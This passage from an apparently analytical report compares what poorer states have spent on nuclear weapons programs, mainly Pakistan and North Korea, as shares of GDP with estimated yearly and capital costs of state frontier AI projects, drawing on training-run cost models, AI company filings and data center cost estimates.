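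Alicia Sanders-Zakre, who designed the method, calls its findings "a best estimate" in Ploughshares' *Why What We Don’t Know About Nuclear Weapons Spending Is a Problem*. An error of a few hundred million dollars hardly matters for the worldwide total that campaigners want, but it is a serious problem for a study that uses North Korea to judge what a small economy can pay.

Daum's *North Korea spends money it needs for food on missiles* reports the same South Korean defense institute's estimate that the 63 ballistic missiles North Korea fired in 2022 cost over $560 million. That would account for most of ICAN's yearly figure, so total spending near $650 million is believable if it includes missiles. But Jang's *North Korea* reports that North Korean propaganda outlets insisted such missiles cost less than a tenth of what foreigners think. The outlets have an obvious motive to understate the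 cost, though North Korean wages, on which they base the claim, are indeed low.

### Cheap labor, exchange rates and uncertain GDP

Kim Min-gyu, a North Korean diplomat who defected in 2009, told Reuters that the program's workers are unpaid and make everything except a few key imported parts. Pakistan pays its staff, but Khan's figures come to only about $3,200 per person per year. Estimates that price this labor at American or South Korean wages measure what the program would cost at those wages, which can be several times what the government paid.

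Purchasing power parity, a conversion that adjusts for lower local prices, has a similar effect. North Korea announced military spending of $570 million for 2009. The South Korean institute's estimate, which uses purchasing power parity, is $8.77 billion, or 15 times as much, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *DPRK military spending estimated at US$8.7b, but rumors of problems grow* (2011). The gap reflects both hidden spending and the price adjustment, and outsiders can't tell how much comes from each.

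A GDP share is only meaningful if the cost and the GDP use the same prices. Dividing a cost at purchasing power parity by GDP at market exchange rates overstates the burden. ICAN's 35% may contain this error, since the $25 billion of national income came from a separate calculation. The error would mostly cancel in ICAN's final result, but it would remain in any claim that North Korea spends a third of its income on the military.

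North Korea's GDP is a rough guess. The Korea Economic Institute's *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China* explains that the country has no credible central bank or functioning financial system, and that prices vary widely between regions. The South Korean central bank's estimates remain the standard source because there are few alternatives. It put North Korea's 2024 GDP at $25.3 billion, almost 50% above the UN's estimate. A program that cost $500 million would be 2% of GDP by the South Korean estimate and 2.9% by the UN's.

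### Both programs as shares of GDP

The shares below use World Bank GDP figures for Pakistan, except in 2025, when the figure is from the International Monetary Fund. For North Korea's development period, they use an assumed average GDP of $20 billion, a round number between the UN and South Korean estimates. Construction of the program's main reactor began in 1979, so the table spreads North Korea's development costs over 1980–2013.

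| Program and scope | Cost | Period | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, first weapon (1975 request) | $0.45 billion | 1975–82 | 0.3% |
| Pakistan, weapons and missiles (unnamed official) | $3.2 billion | 32 years | 0.25% |
| Pakistan, development (Sud) | $12 billion | 1978–89 | 3.4% |
| Pakistan, yearly cost without missiles | $0.3 billion | 2009 | 0.2% |
| Pakistan, yearly cost with missiles | $0.8–1.5 billion | 2009–25 | 0.4–0.5% |
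| Pakistan, highest yearly estimates | $2.2–2.5 billion | 2011–12 | 1.0–1.1% |
| North Korea, nuclear only | $1.1–1.5 billion | 1980–2013 | 0.2% |
| North Korea, nuclear and missiles | $3.2 billion | 1980–2013 | 0.5% |
| North Korea, anonymous expert | $6.6 billion | 1980–2012 | 1.0% |
| North Korea, yearly cost with missiles (ICAN) | $0.66 billion | 2025 | 2.1% (0.4–3.5%) |

Averages over three decades understate spending in the peak years. If North Korea spent its $1.1–1.5 billion within ten years, the nuclear work cost 0.6–0.8% of GDP a year, and with missiles the share could have reached 1.6%. These shorter periods are more relevant to AI, because a state that spread a frontier project over 30 years would fall behind.

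The evidence therefore supports 0.5% of GDP a year as a level of spending for a poor state that badly wants a nuclear weapon. North Korea may have reached 2%, but the estimates behind that figure are too weak to establish it. Sud's column is the only support for sustained spending of 3% or more in either country.

### Why later programs cost less

Enrichment was the largest expense of the Manhattan Project, and later builders had a better method, the gas centrifuge. A gaseous diffusion plant pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, which let the lighter uranium-235 through slightly faster. Each pass raises its concentration by less than half a percent of its previous value, so a plant needs thousands of stages, huge buildings and a large supply of electricity. A centrifuge spins the gas at very high speed, which pushes the heavier uranium-238 outward. Each stage separates the two much more,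 so a few dozen stages are enough, and modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity.

K-25, the American diffusion plant, cost $512 million, or roughly $9 billion at today's consumer prices. North Korea's enrichment work cost $200–400 million, according to the South Korean estimates. K-25 could enrich far more uranium, so the comparison overstates how much cheaper centrifuges are. But a state that wants only a few bombs can build a small centrifuge plant and add machines later, whereas a small diffusion plant makes little sense.

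Pakistan did not have to invent its centrifuge because the metallurgist A.Q. Khan brought European designs home in the 1970s. China then gave help that no budget figure includes. A.Q. Khan said it supplied 15 tonnes of uranium gas for the centrifuges, a bomb design, technical advice and 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, enough for two weapons. In return, he said, Pakistan gave China the centrifuge designs and trained its technicians.

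North Korea also started with foreign help. According to the South Korean defense ministry's *2018 Defense White Paper*, China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with North Korea in 1959, and the Soviet Union trained North Korean experts and helped the country obtain a research reactor in 1963. North Korea also had its own uranium. A former South Korean official told Reuters that the country probably saved money on safety too.

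Both countries also knew from the start that a bomb would work, so they did not need to pay for several methods at once as Groves had. They could work on a small scale and slowly, and slow work lowers the cost per year even when it doesn't reduce the total. Pakistan took about 26 years from the start of its program to its first test, and North Korea took 27 from the start of reactor construction.

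Copying saves an AI project less on hardware than on research. Centrifuges were a cheaper way to enrich uranium, and Pakistan could build them at home with imported parts. But a state that copies an AI model's design still needs advanced chips to train it.

### South Africa, Libya and Iraq

South Africa's program cost less than Pakistan's or North Korea's. The country built six simple gun-type bombs and later dismantled them. When President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program in 1993, he put its cost at up to 800 million rand, about $250 million at that year's exchange rate. That is less than 0.1% of South Africa's GDP over the 1980s, although the country could draw on a large mining industry and civilian nuclear research.

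Libya tried to buy a ready-made nuclear weapons program. It reportedly paid A.Q. Khan's smuggling network $100 million or more for centrifuges, uranium gas and a bomb design. As an oil exporter, Libya could easily afford this, but it lacked the engineers to make the equipment work. It gave up the program in 2003 without having enriched any significant amount of uranium.

Iraq spent far more and also failed. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that it spent 10 to 20 times the minimum cost, which comes to $2–4 billion. Iraq's GDP was very roughly $50 billion a year in the 1980s, so over ten years the program cost 0.4–0.8% of GDP a year, a share as large as Pakistan's or larger. Much of the money went into electromagnetic separation, the method used at the wartime Y-12 plant, because Iraq could build the equipment without triggering export controls.

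The successful and unsuccessful programs thus took similar shares of GDP. Pakistan's and North Korea's programs were unusual in producing weapons, not in how little they cost. A count of states based on GDP alone would include several that, like Libya, could pay for a program but fail to build a weapon.

### Lost trade and aid

Direct spending doesn't include the effects of sanctions, lost aid and lost trade, which may have cost North Korea much more than the weapons did. Snyder's *The Economic Costs of North Korean Nuclear Development* projected in 2013 that keeping the program would cost the country over $100 billion in trade by 2020, about half of it with South Korea. North Korea's total trade in 2012 was below $10 billion.

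The lost income would be smaller than the lost trade, because a country has to pay for its imports and for the materials in its exports. If a tenth of the missing trade would have become income, the loss would be about $1.25 billion a year over eight years, or 5% of a $25 billion economy. That is still more than twice the share that ICAN estimates North Korea spent on the program itself. Snyder also assumes that North Korea would have opened its economy if it had no nuclear weapons, but its rulers had other reasons not to.

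Pakistan's losses were large but temporary. The United States had been giving it around $600 million a year when aid stopped in October 1990, equal to about 1.5% of Pakistan's GDP and several times the program's likely direct cost. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. It has since provided an estimated $34 billion in military and economic assistance, according to Mian, while Pakistan continued to expand its arsenal.

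North Korea has also found a patron in Russia. According to The Moscow Times, South Korean intelligence estimates that the North earned $13 billion over three years by sending Russia weapons and troops. Governments that expect sanctions to fade when a great power needs their help will give less weight in advance to the losses sanctions cause.

These indirect costs mainly affect whether a government wants to start a program. They don't reduce the share of GDP it can spend, except by shrinking GDP itself. Adding them to the nuclear figures would make 5% of GDP or more look like an affordable budget for an AI project, even though the indirect costs were never government spending.

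Foreign currency is an exception, because sanctions directly reduce what a state can buy abroad. North Korea's recorded exports in 2024 were only $360 million, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. North Korea can run a nuclear program that ICAN values at $656 million because most of the work is done at home. Buying $656 million of foreign chips would take nearly twice its recorded export earnings, though these exclude arms sales to Russia and stolen cryptocurrency.

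## What it costs to develop a frontier model

OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, about ten times the cost of its final training runs. The whole company's costs reached $34 billion in 2025. Of these figures, the cost of a state's own project would be closest to the R&D compute spending, plus the cost of staff.

### Pricing a training run

Cottier and colleagues built their cost model from data on 41 AI models, each among the ten largest of its time by training compute. They start with the purchase price of each chip and its server, and add 23% for the network that links the cluster. They then mark the price down for age, because newer chips do more computing per dollar. A chip loses about 28% of its value in a year on their figures. The run pays only for the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

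hardware cost = value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.322

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. The figure 0.322 is the yearly rate of depreciation. Electricity is an additional cost, equal to the number of chip-hours times the power each chip draws (including cooling) times the price of a kilowatt-hour.

The researchers also estimated the full cost of developing four models. They multiplied the compute of the final training run by 1.2 to 4 to cover experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. For staff, they typically assumed that each contributor did the equivalent of a fifth of a full-time job, and that a full-time year cost about $330,000, including equity.

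A developer that trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days uses 43.2 million chip-hours. Each chip costs $40,000 with its server, or $49,200 with networking included. If the run starts a year after the chip's release, this hardware is worth about $35,600 per chip by then.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the final run | $35,600 × 43.2 million ÷ 8,760 × 0.322 | $57 million |
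| Electricity | 43.2 million hours × 0.9 kW × $0.08 | $3 million |
| Other development compute | 1.2 × $60 million | $72 million |
| Research staff | 1,000 people × 20% × $330,000 | $66 million |
| Total | | $198 million |

The final training run comes to $60 million, less than a third of the total development cost. Buying the cluster would cost $984 million, about sixteen times as much.

Rental prices offer a check on the hardware figure. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $65–130 million. Cottier and colleagues likewise got results about twice as high on average when they used cloud prices, which include the cloud provider's profit. Two estimates of the same run can therefore differ by a factor of two just because one uses hardware costs and the other uses rental prices.

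AI chips make up 44% of the hardware and energy cost on average, the rest of the server 29%, and the connections within the cluster 17%. A state that buys smuggled chips still needs the other hardware and the energy, which together make up more than half of the cost, although much of this is easier to get.

### How fast the price rose

The cost of the largest final training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose production cost outsiders can only estimate, raises the factor to about 3. The most expensive run in the data, at $40 million, was for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4 and projected that the largest run would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead gives a range of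 $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion.

The trend comes from old data, but it has held up reasonably well where anyone can test it. It implies that the largest training run of early 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, cost about $220 million, or perhaps $440 million at rental prices. That is consistent with the $0.5 billion OpenAI spent on all its final runs in 2024, including the one for GPT-4.5. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. That figure was too high for OpenAI, unless he was counting more than the final run.

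Developers now publish much less about their hardware and training times, so estimates for recent models usually start from the number of operations. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves, which Denain and Wu assume to be 15–35% in pre-training. The draft agreement described earlier would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. On an H100-class chip at 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a run of that size costs about $2.2 million. Across Denain and Wu's full ranges for utilization and price, it costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. A run at the draft's limit therefore costs far less than a frontier developer spends, and the price alone would stop almost no one from attempting it.

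The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The model must generate long answers before learning from them, and chips do this inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 5%, each operation costs five times as much as at 25%. As developers shift effort into this stage, estimates based on FLOP counts increasingly understate the cost.

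Cost estimates can be highly uncertain even for a known model. Denain and Wu's estimate of the cost of Hailuo 02, a video model that MiniMax released in 2025, ranges from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million.

### Experiments and unreleased models

In 2024, OpenAI spent 10.4 times as much on total R&D compute as on final training runs. The multiple was 4.4 at MiniMax and 8.1 at Z.ai. All three are above the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed.

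Part of the gap comes from a difference in scope. Cottier and colleagues aimed to count the compute that went into one model, and they took their factor from older projects such as GPT-3. Denain and Wu count all the R&D compute a company uses in a year. The wider count is better for estimating a state's costs, because its researchers would have failures too. Using OpenAI's multiple instead of 2.2 would raise the compute cost of the hypothetical project above from $132 million to about $625 million.

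MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but not the cost of individual training runs. Denain and Wu estimated those costs from the size of the released models. They matched each year of spending to the models released over a year that began one quarter later, because companies spend the money before they release the model. Final training runs made up an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. Excluding the runs for its video models lowers the share to 12.2%, but this is a lower limit because the total still includes the research behind those models.

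The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs, while engineers tune a final run to keep them busy, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of the budget. An inspector who counts operations would therefore get a different ratio from a finance ministry that counts dollars for the same project.

If following the leaders reduces the number of experiments a company needs, followers should devote a larger share of their compute to final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern if its video models are counted, but Z.ai does not. Total spending is stronger evidence that catching up is cheap. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in a year, 35 times MiniMax's $141 million and 23 times Z.ai's $216 million. Part of that difference is what the smaller companies saved by following others, and part is what OpenAI spent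 to get better models.

Developers that follow the leaders can also copy from their models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own. A state can't count on copying if the leading developers close off access or an agreement stops them from releasing anything new.

### Why DeepSeek-V3 did not cost $6 million

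The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with a technical report that put the training cost at $5.576 million. Many readers took this as the price of matching American developers. DeepSeek calculated the figure using the simplest form of the rental method, multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips.

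DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out staff costs and treated the chips as rented by the hour. The training run used 2,048 chips for a little under two months. At the launch price of about $34,000 each, that many H100s would cost about $70 million, not including servers and networking.

If V3 had been DeepSeek's only model and the company had divided its compute as OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai did, its R&D compute would have cost $25–58 million. The figure was probably higher, since DeepSeek was also developing other models. A small Pacific island state with a GDP of about $1.1 billion could afford $5.6 million a year by spending 0.5% of GDP, a share based on Pakistan's nuclear program, but nobody expects such a state to build a frontier model.

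### What two catch-up companies spend

MiniMax and Z.ai are the nearest thing to a public price list for a catch-up project. Epoch AI sorted the expenses in their listing documents into categories:

| | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first six months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $142 million | $183 million |
| Serving customers | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
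| Other | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total | $314 million | $312 million |

Serving customers made up only 12% of expenses at MiniMax and 3% at Z.ai. Excluding that cost, expenses scaled up to a full year were $368 million at MiniMax and $606 million at Z.ai, an average of just under $0.5 billion.

That average is uncertain because of problems with the figures for Z.ai and MiniMax. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025 but only $216 million over the 12 months to the same date, so it had spent just $33 million in the previous half-year. With spending growing that fast, doubling the half-year figure makes sense only as a measure of the pace Z.ai had reached. For MiniMax, Epoch AI's breakdown gives $142 million for nine months, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for 12 months that include the same nine. These figures can't both be right unless MiniMax spent practically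 nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If the longer period is correct, MiniMax spent little more than $200 million a year on compute and staff.

Both companies also rented most or all of their computing. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only what the company paid outside suppliers and omits the hardware it owned. A state that cannot rent would spend more in the first year.

### Anthropic's accounts

Much better evidence about a frontier developer became available in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and American law required it to first file a prospectus, called an S-1. Before that, outsiders relied on leaks, and Epoch AI's $9.7 billion estimate for 2025 rested on Anthropic's projections from late that year.

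Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Spending on compute and infrastructure had tripled from 2024. Earlier leaks were quite accurate on compute, at $6.8 billion, but missed nearly half of the other expenses. The projections behind the leaks used a measure of profit that often excludes pay in shares, which may explain most of the difference.

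Costs then rose steeply. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), including $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). It spent $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone, according to figures that Sacra, a research firm covering private companies, took from the amended filing. Total expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The first-quarter figures below are calculated by subtraction, using that quarter's operating loss of $1.7 billion.

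| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | All operating expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $17.5 billion |

At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would spend $39 billion a year on compute and $70 billion in total. Neither figure is a clean measure of what its technology costs. The company, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), said that in that quarter it had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its long-term ones, and had booked $2.0 billion for matching its employees' charitable donations with shares. The donations have nothing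 to do with building models, but a state in a hurry might also have to pay the premium on short-term compute. If short-term contracts cost 50% more than long-term ones (an assumption, since Anthropic has not published the premium), the same capacity would have cost $8.2 billion in the quarter, or $33 billion a year, under long-term contracts.

Anthropic's expenses are close to a pure rental price, because cloud companies own the chips and charge Anthropic for their use. The yearly figures therefore already include the suppliers' depreciation and profit. Anthropic's own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). But the company is starting to lease equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chipmaker Broadcom (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its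 IPO*). Accountants treat such leases more like purchases and spread their cost over time, so later quarters will be harder to compare with earlier ones.

### Commitments are not yearly costs

Reuters, working from a version of Anthropic's prospectus that was not yet public, reported that the company planned to spend $518 billion on cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in the coming year. That can't be right as a yearly figure, because it is 13 times the company's annualized third-quarter compute spending and over three times the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit it had available at the end of September.

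Forlini describes contracts that last from one to 20 years and total $542–567 billion. A week later, the amended filing raised the total for commitments and leases to $895.4 billion. Spread evenly over 20 years, that total comes to about $45 billion a year, close to the current pace. The total would be a fair measure of how much Anthropic expects to grow, but it doesn't show what a state would have to pay this year or next.

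Developers have to reserve capacity far in advance. Anthropic usually does so 12 to 18 months ahead, and according to Tully, about 70% of the contract value he counted is non-cancellable. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that leases aircraft and has to pay for them whether or not the seats are full.

### Separating research from customer service

The share of Anthropic's compute that goes into developing models matters more to a state than any of the totals. The reported expense combines research with serving customers. The company does not disclose how many tokens (the small pieces of text in which it measures usage) its models process for customers, or what each token costs. Strauss and O'Reilly want the regulator to demand both figures.

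For 2025 there is at least the leaked split, in which training took about 60% of compute. Applied to the reported $7.33 billion, that makes $4.4 billion for R&D and $2.9 billion for customers. Taking the customers' part out of total expenses leaves $9.7 billion. (That this equals Epoch AI's old estimate for the whole company is a coincidence.)

The 2025 split can't be applied to 2026. In 2025, serving cost Anthropic about 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving would have cost $6.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.2 billion in the third. Each figure exceeds Anthropic's total compute spending for that quarter. Serving costs must therefore have fallen sharply relative to revenue, because of higher prices, more efficient models or both. The table shows what would be left for research in the third quarter under different assumptions.

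| Cost of serving per dollar of revenue | Left for R&D compute | At a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $6.5 billion | $26 billion |
| 30 cents | $4.8 billion | $19 billion |
| 40 cents | $3.1 billion | $12 billion |
| 50 cents | $1.4 billion | $6 billion |

The last row looks unlikely, since it would mean that Anthropic's R&D compute had grown by only about a quarter since 2025 while its total compute spending multiplied. A figure between $12 billion and $26 billion a year seems more plausible, but Anthropic has published nothing that rules out one slightly outside that range.

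The other unknown is the cost of staff. Excluding compute and the donation charge, Anthropic spent $5.7 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $23 billion a year. This covers researchers and engineers but also sales, administration and pay in shares. Leaving out pay in shares lowers research staff's portion of the development cost from 29–49% to 19–33% for the four models Cottier and colleagues studied. A government has no shares to offer, but it can pay local salaries or order people to take part, as long as it can stop them from leaving for companies that pay far more.

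If half of Anthropic's other costs supported research, development as a whole would cost $17–37 billion a year across the four rows of the table. That share is a guess, but counting all of those other costs would raise the top of the range to only $49 billion.

OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on a leaked financial statement that the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's costs were 2.7 times Anthropic's that year, although the two companies' models were broadly similar in ability. OpenAI served a much larger consumer business, but the published totals don't show how much of the gap that explains.

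### Three yearly prices

These figures support three prices for a state project, all per year and all for computing at commercial rates.

| Project | Yearly price | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up project | $0.5 billion | $0.2–0.6 billion |
| Frontier developer of 2025 | $10 billion | $7 billion to well above $10 billion |
| Frontier developer of late 2026 | up to $40 billion | $17–40 billion |

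The catch-up price is what MiniMax and Z.ai spent in 2025, not counting spending on customers. It buys a model behind the frontier, built by a team that already has years of experience. It also assumes that others keep publishing research or leave their models open to copying. A state starting without such a team would pay more or wait longer. The price of reaching a fixed capability falls every year, so this figure will soon be out of date.

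The $10 billion estimate is Anthropic's total cost for 2025, excluding the cost of serving customers. Counting only half of the non-compute expenses lowers the estimate to $7 billion. The upper end of the range depends on OpenAI, whose research budget must have been less than its total costs of $34 billion but could easily have exceeded Anthropic's.

The $40 billion figure is Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that pays for serving users, which a state could skip, but a state would also have to pay its researchers. On the assumptions above, these two adjustments bring the total below $40 billion, so the figure works better as a ceiling than as a best guess. The ceiling is about a third of the Manhattan Project's peak-year cost, converted by GDP share. It may not hold for long, because Anthropic's compute spending more than tripled between the last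 quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

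## What the data centers cost

The prices in the previous section are mostly rental prices. If foreign cloud companies refuse to serve a state, it has to build its own data center and pay for most of it before training starts. At about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, a site with 100,000 recent Nvidia chips costs around $8 billion.

### The cost of a gigawatt

Analysts estimate a data center's cost from the power it can draw, because the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat from one generation to the next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, buildings, construction labor, and mechanical and electrical equipment. The current model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers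 and networks and $12 billion for construction. Both documents also give roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

All three figures are consistent with a single estimate, because "gigawatt" refers to a different measure of power in each. Server power is what the AI servers draw. IT power also covers the rest of the computing equipment, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 times server power. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses, which raise the total by another 20% at the large cloud companies and 40% elsewhere. The table applies these ratios to a $44 billion site.

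| Power measured | Size of the site | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Server power | 1.00 GW | $44 billion |
| IT power | 1.14 GW | $38.6 billion |
| Facility power | 1.37–1.60 GW | $28–32 billion |

The drop from $44 billion to $38 billion therefore probably reflects a change of unit rather than a fall in prices. Multiplying $44 billion by a site's facility power overstates the site's cost by 37–60%.

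Other estimates differ by more than units can explain. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia's own figure was $50–60 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated as much as $60–80 billion, including $40–50 billion for computing, according to an article carried by Webull. The bank Barclays put the computing part at $32.5–42 billion. Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, expects a site with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

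Nvidia's computing figure is roughly its own potential revenue, which gives it a reason to estimate high. Bernstein thought Nvidia was also looking ahead to more expensive chips, and Foxconn's estimate supports this. Foxconn assumes 3,557 server racks at $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total, while Bernstein puts the computing hardware in a current rack at $3.4 million. If Foxconn is right, the cost per watt is no longer constant, and Epoch AI's figure will be too low for sites built from 2027.

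Bernstein also estimated that Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29% of the total cost, or $10 billion per gigawatt. A state that makes its own chips does not pay that margin, but it still needs the generators, transformers and cooling, which account for close to a third of the total.

### From chips to megawatts and dollars

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis is a good basis for a worked example because the company disclosed both its chips and its power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of server power. The conversion takes three steps:

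1. Server power per chip: 210 MW ÷ 110,000 = 1.91 kW
2. IT power per chip: 1.91 kW × 1.14 = 2.18 kW
3. Cost per chip: 2.18 kW × $38,000 per kW = about $83,000

Bernstein's figures give almost the same result. Bernstein priced a rack of 72 such chips, including its share of the building, at $5.9 million, or $82,000 per chip.

Each of these chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s. The table assumes that facility power is 1.3 times IT power.

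| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | One gigawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 100,000 | 460,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 253,000 | 1.16 million |
| IT power | 22 MW | 218 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Facility power | 28 MW | 283 MW | 1,300 MW |
| Servers and networks | $0.57 billion | $5.7 billion | $26 billion |
| Construction | $0.26 billion | $2.6 billion | $12 billion |
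| Capital cost | $0.83 billion | $8.3 billion | $38 billion |

The smallest site would probably cost somewhat more than this, since some expenses do not shrink in proportion to size.

The type of chip matters as much as the number. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kW, so by the same method 100,000 H100s need 145 megawatts and cost $5.5 billion. The H100 cluster costs a third less than the GB200 cluster but provides only 40% of the computing capacity. A state that can get only the older chips pays about 1.7 times as much per H100-equivalent.

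### The cost per year

To turn a capital cost into a yearly one, Epoch AI multiplies it by a capital recovery factor, the fraction that an owner must earn back each year to cover both the purchase and the cost of the money tied up in it. For an interest rate r and a life of n years, the factor is:

r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the building, which lasts longer. One gigawatt of IT power then costs $6.2 billion a year for the computing hardware, $1.6 billion for the building and $0.9 billion to operate. The sum, $8.7 billion, differs from the $8.5 billion quoted earlier because of rounding.

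A state that wants to stay at the frontier should assume a shorter life for its servers. At 8% interest and four years, the factor for servers rises to 0.30 and the total to about $10.3 billion. Foxconn's figures also point to a life of about four years, because it puts yearly hardware depreciation at six times the electricity bill, or $7.8 billion, on racks that cost $32 billion.

Electricity is a minor expense even under pessimistic assumptions. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour and equipment that draws 71% of its maximum power on average, which gives about $0.6 billion a year. Bernstein arrived at $1.3 billion by assuming 15 cents and constant full power.

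Dividing the R&D compute spending in the previous section by the yearly cost of a gigawatt gives the data center capacity that the spending could pay for. The catch-up row uses the average of MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025, scaled to a full year. The other two rows use the estimates for Anthropic.

| Project | R&D compute per year | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up project | $0.28 billion | 33 MW | $1.2 billion |
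| Frontier developer of 2025 | $4.4 billion | 520 MW | $20 billion |
| Frontier developer of late 2026 | $12–26 billion | 1.4–3.1 GW | $54–116 billion |

These estimates of capital cost are somewhat too high because rents include the cloud company's profit. If profit is a fifth of the rent, the estimated power and capital cost both fall by a fifth. Even so, a state without access to the cloud would need around $16 billion up front to match what Anthropic rented for $4.4 billion in 2025.

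For a country with a GDP of $500 billion, a site with 100,000 GB200 chips costs 0.4% of GDP a year over its life, or 0.8% a year if the government pays the whole $8.3 billion during two years of construction.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the world's largest known AI data center at the end of November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives the costs of New Carlisle and Stargate Abilene below, and its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives the cost of Fairwater Atlanta. Each cost marked with an asterisk is the site's IT power multiplied by $38 million per megawatt.

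| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | $47 billion* |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31 billion |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | $26 billion* |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | $24 billion |

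These costs are estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error in power produces a proportional error in cost, so New Carlisle could plausibly have cost from $28 billion to $55 billion. Epoch AI also applies the same cost per megawatt to all hardware, but Amazon designs its own chips, and Bernstein estimated that custom chips reduce the total cost by about 19%.

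In August 2024 the largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. In *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, Cottier (2026) fitted a trend to the ten record holders since then and found that capacity grew 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. The rate is uncertain because there are so few observations, and simulations that added random errors to the data gave rates from 2.3 to 5.1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), using earlier data, had found a doubling every nine months.

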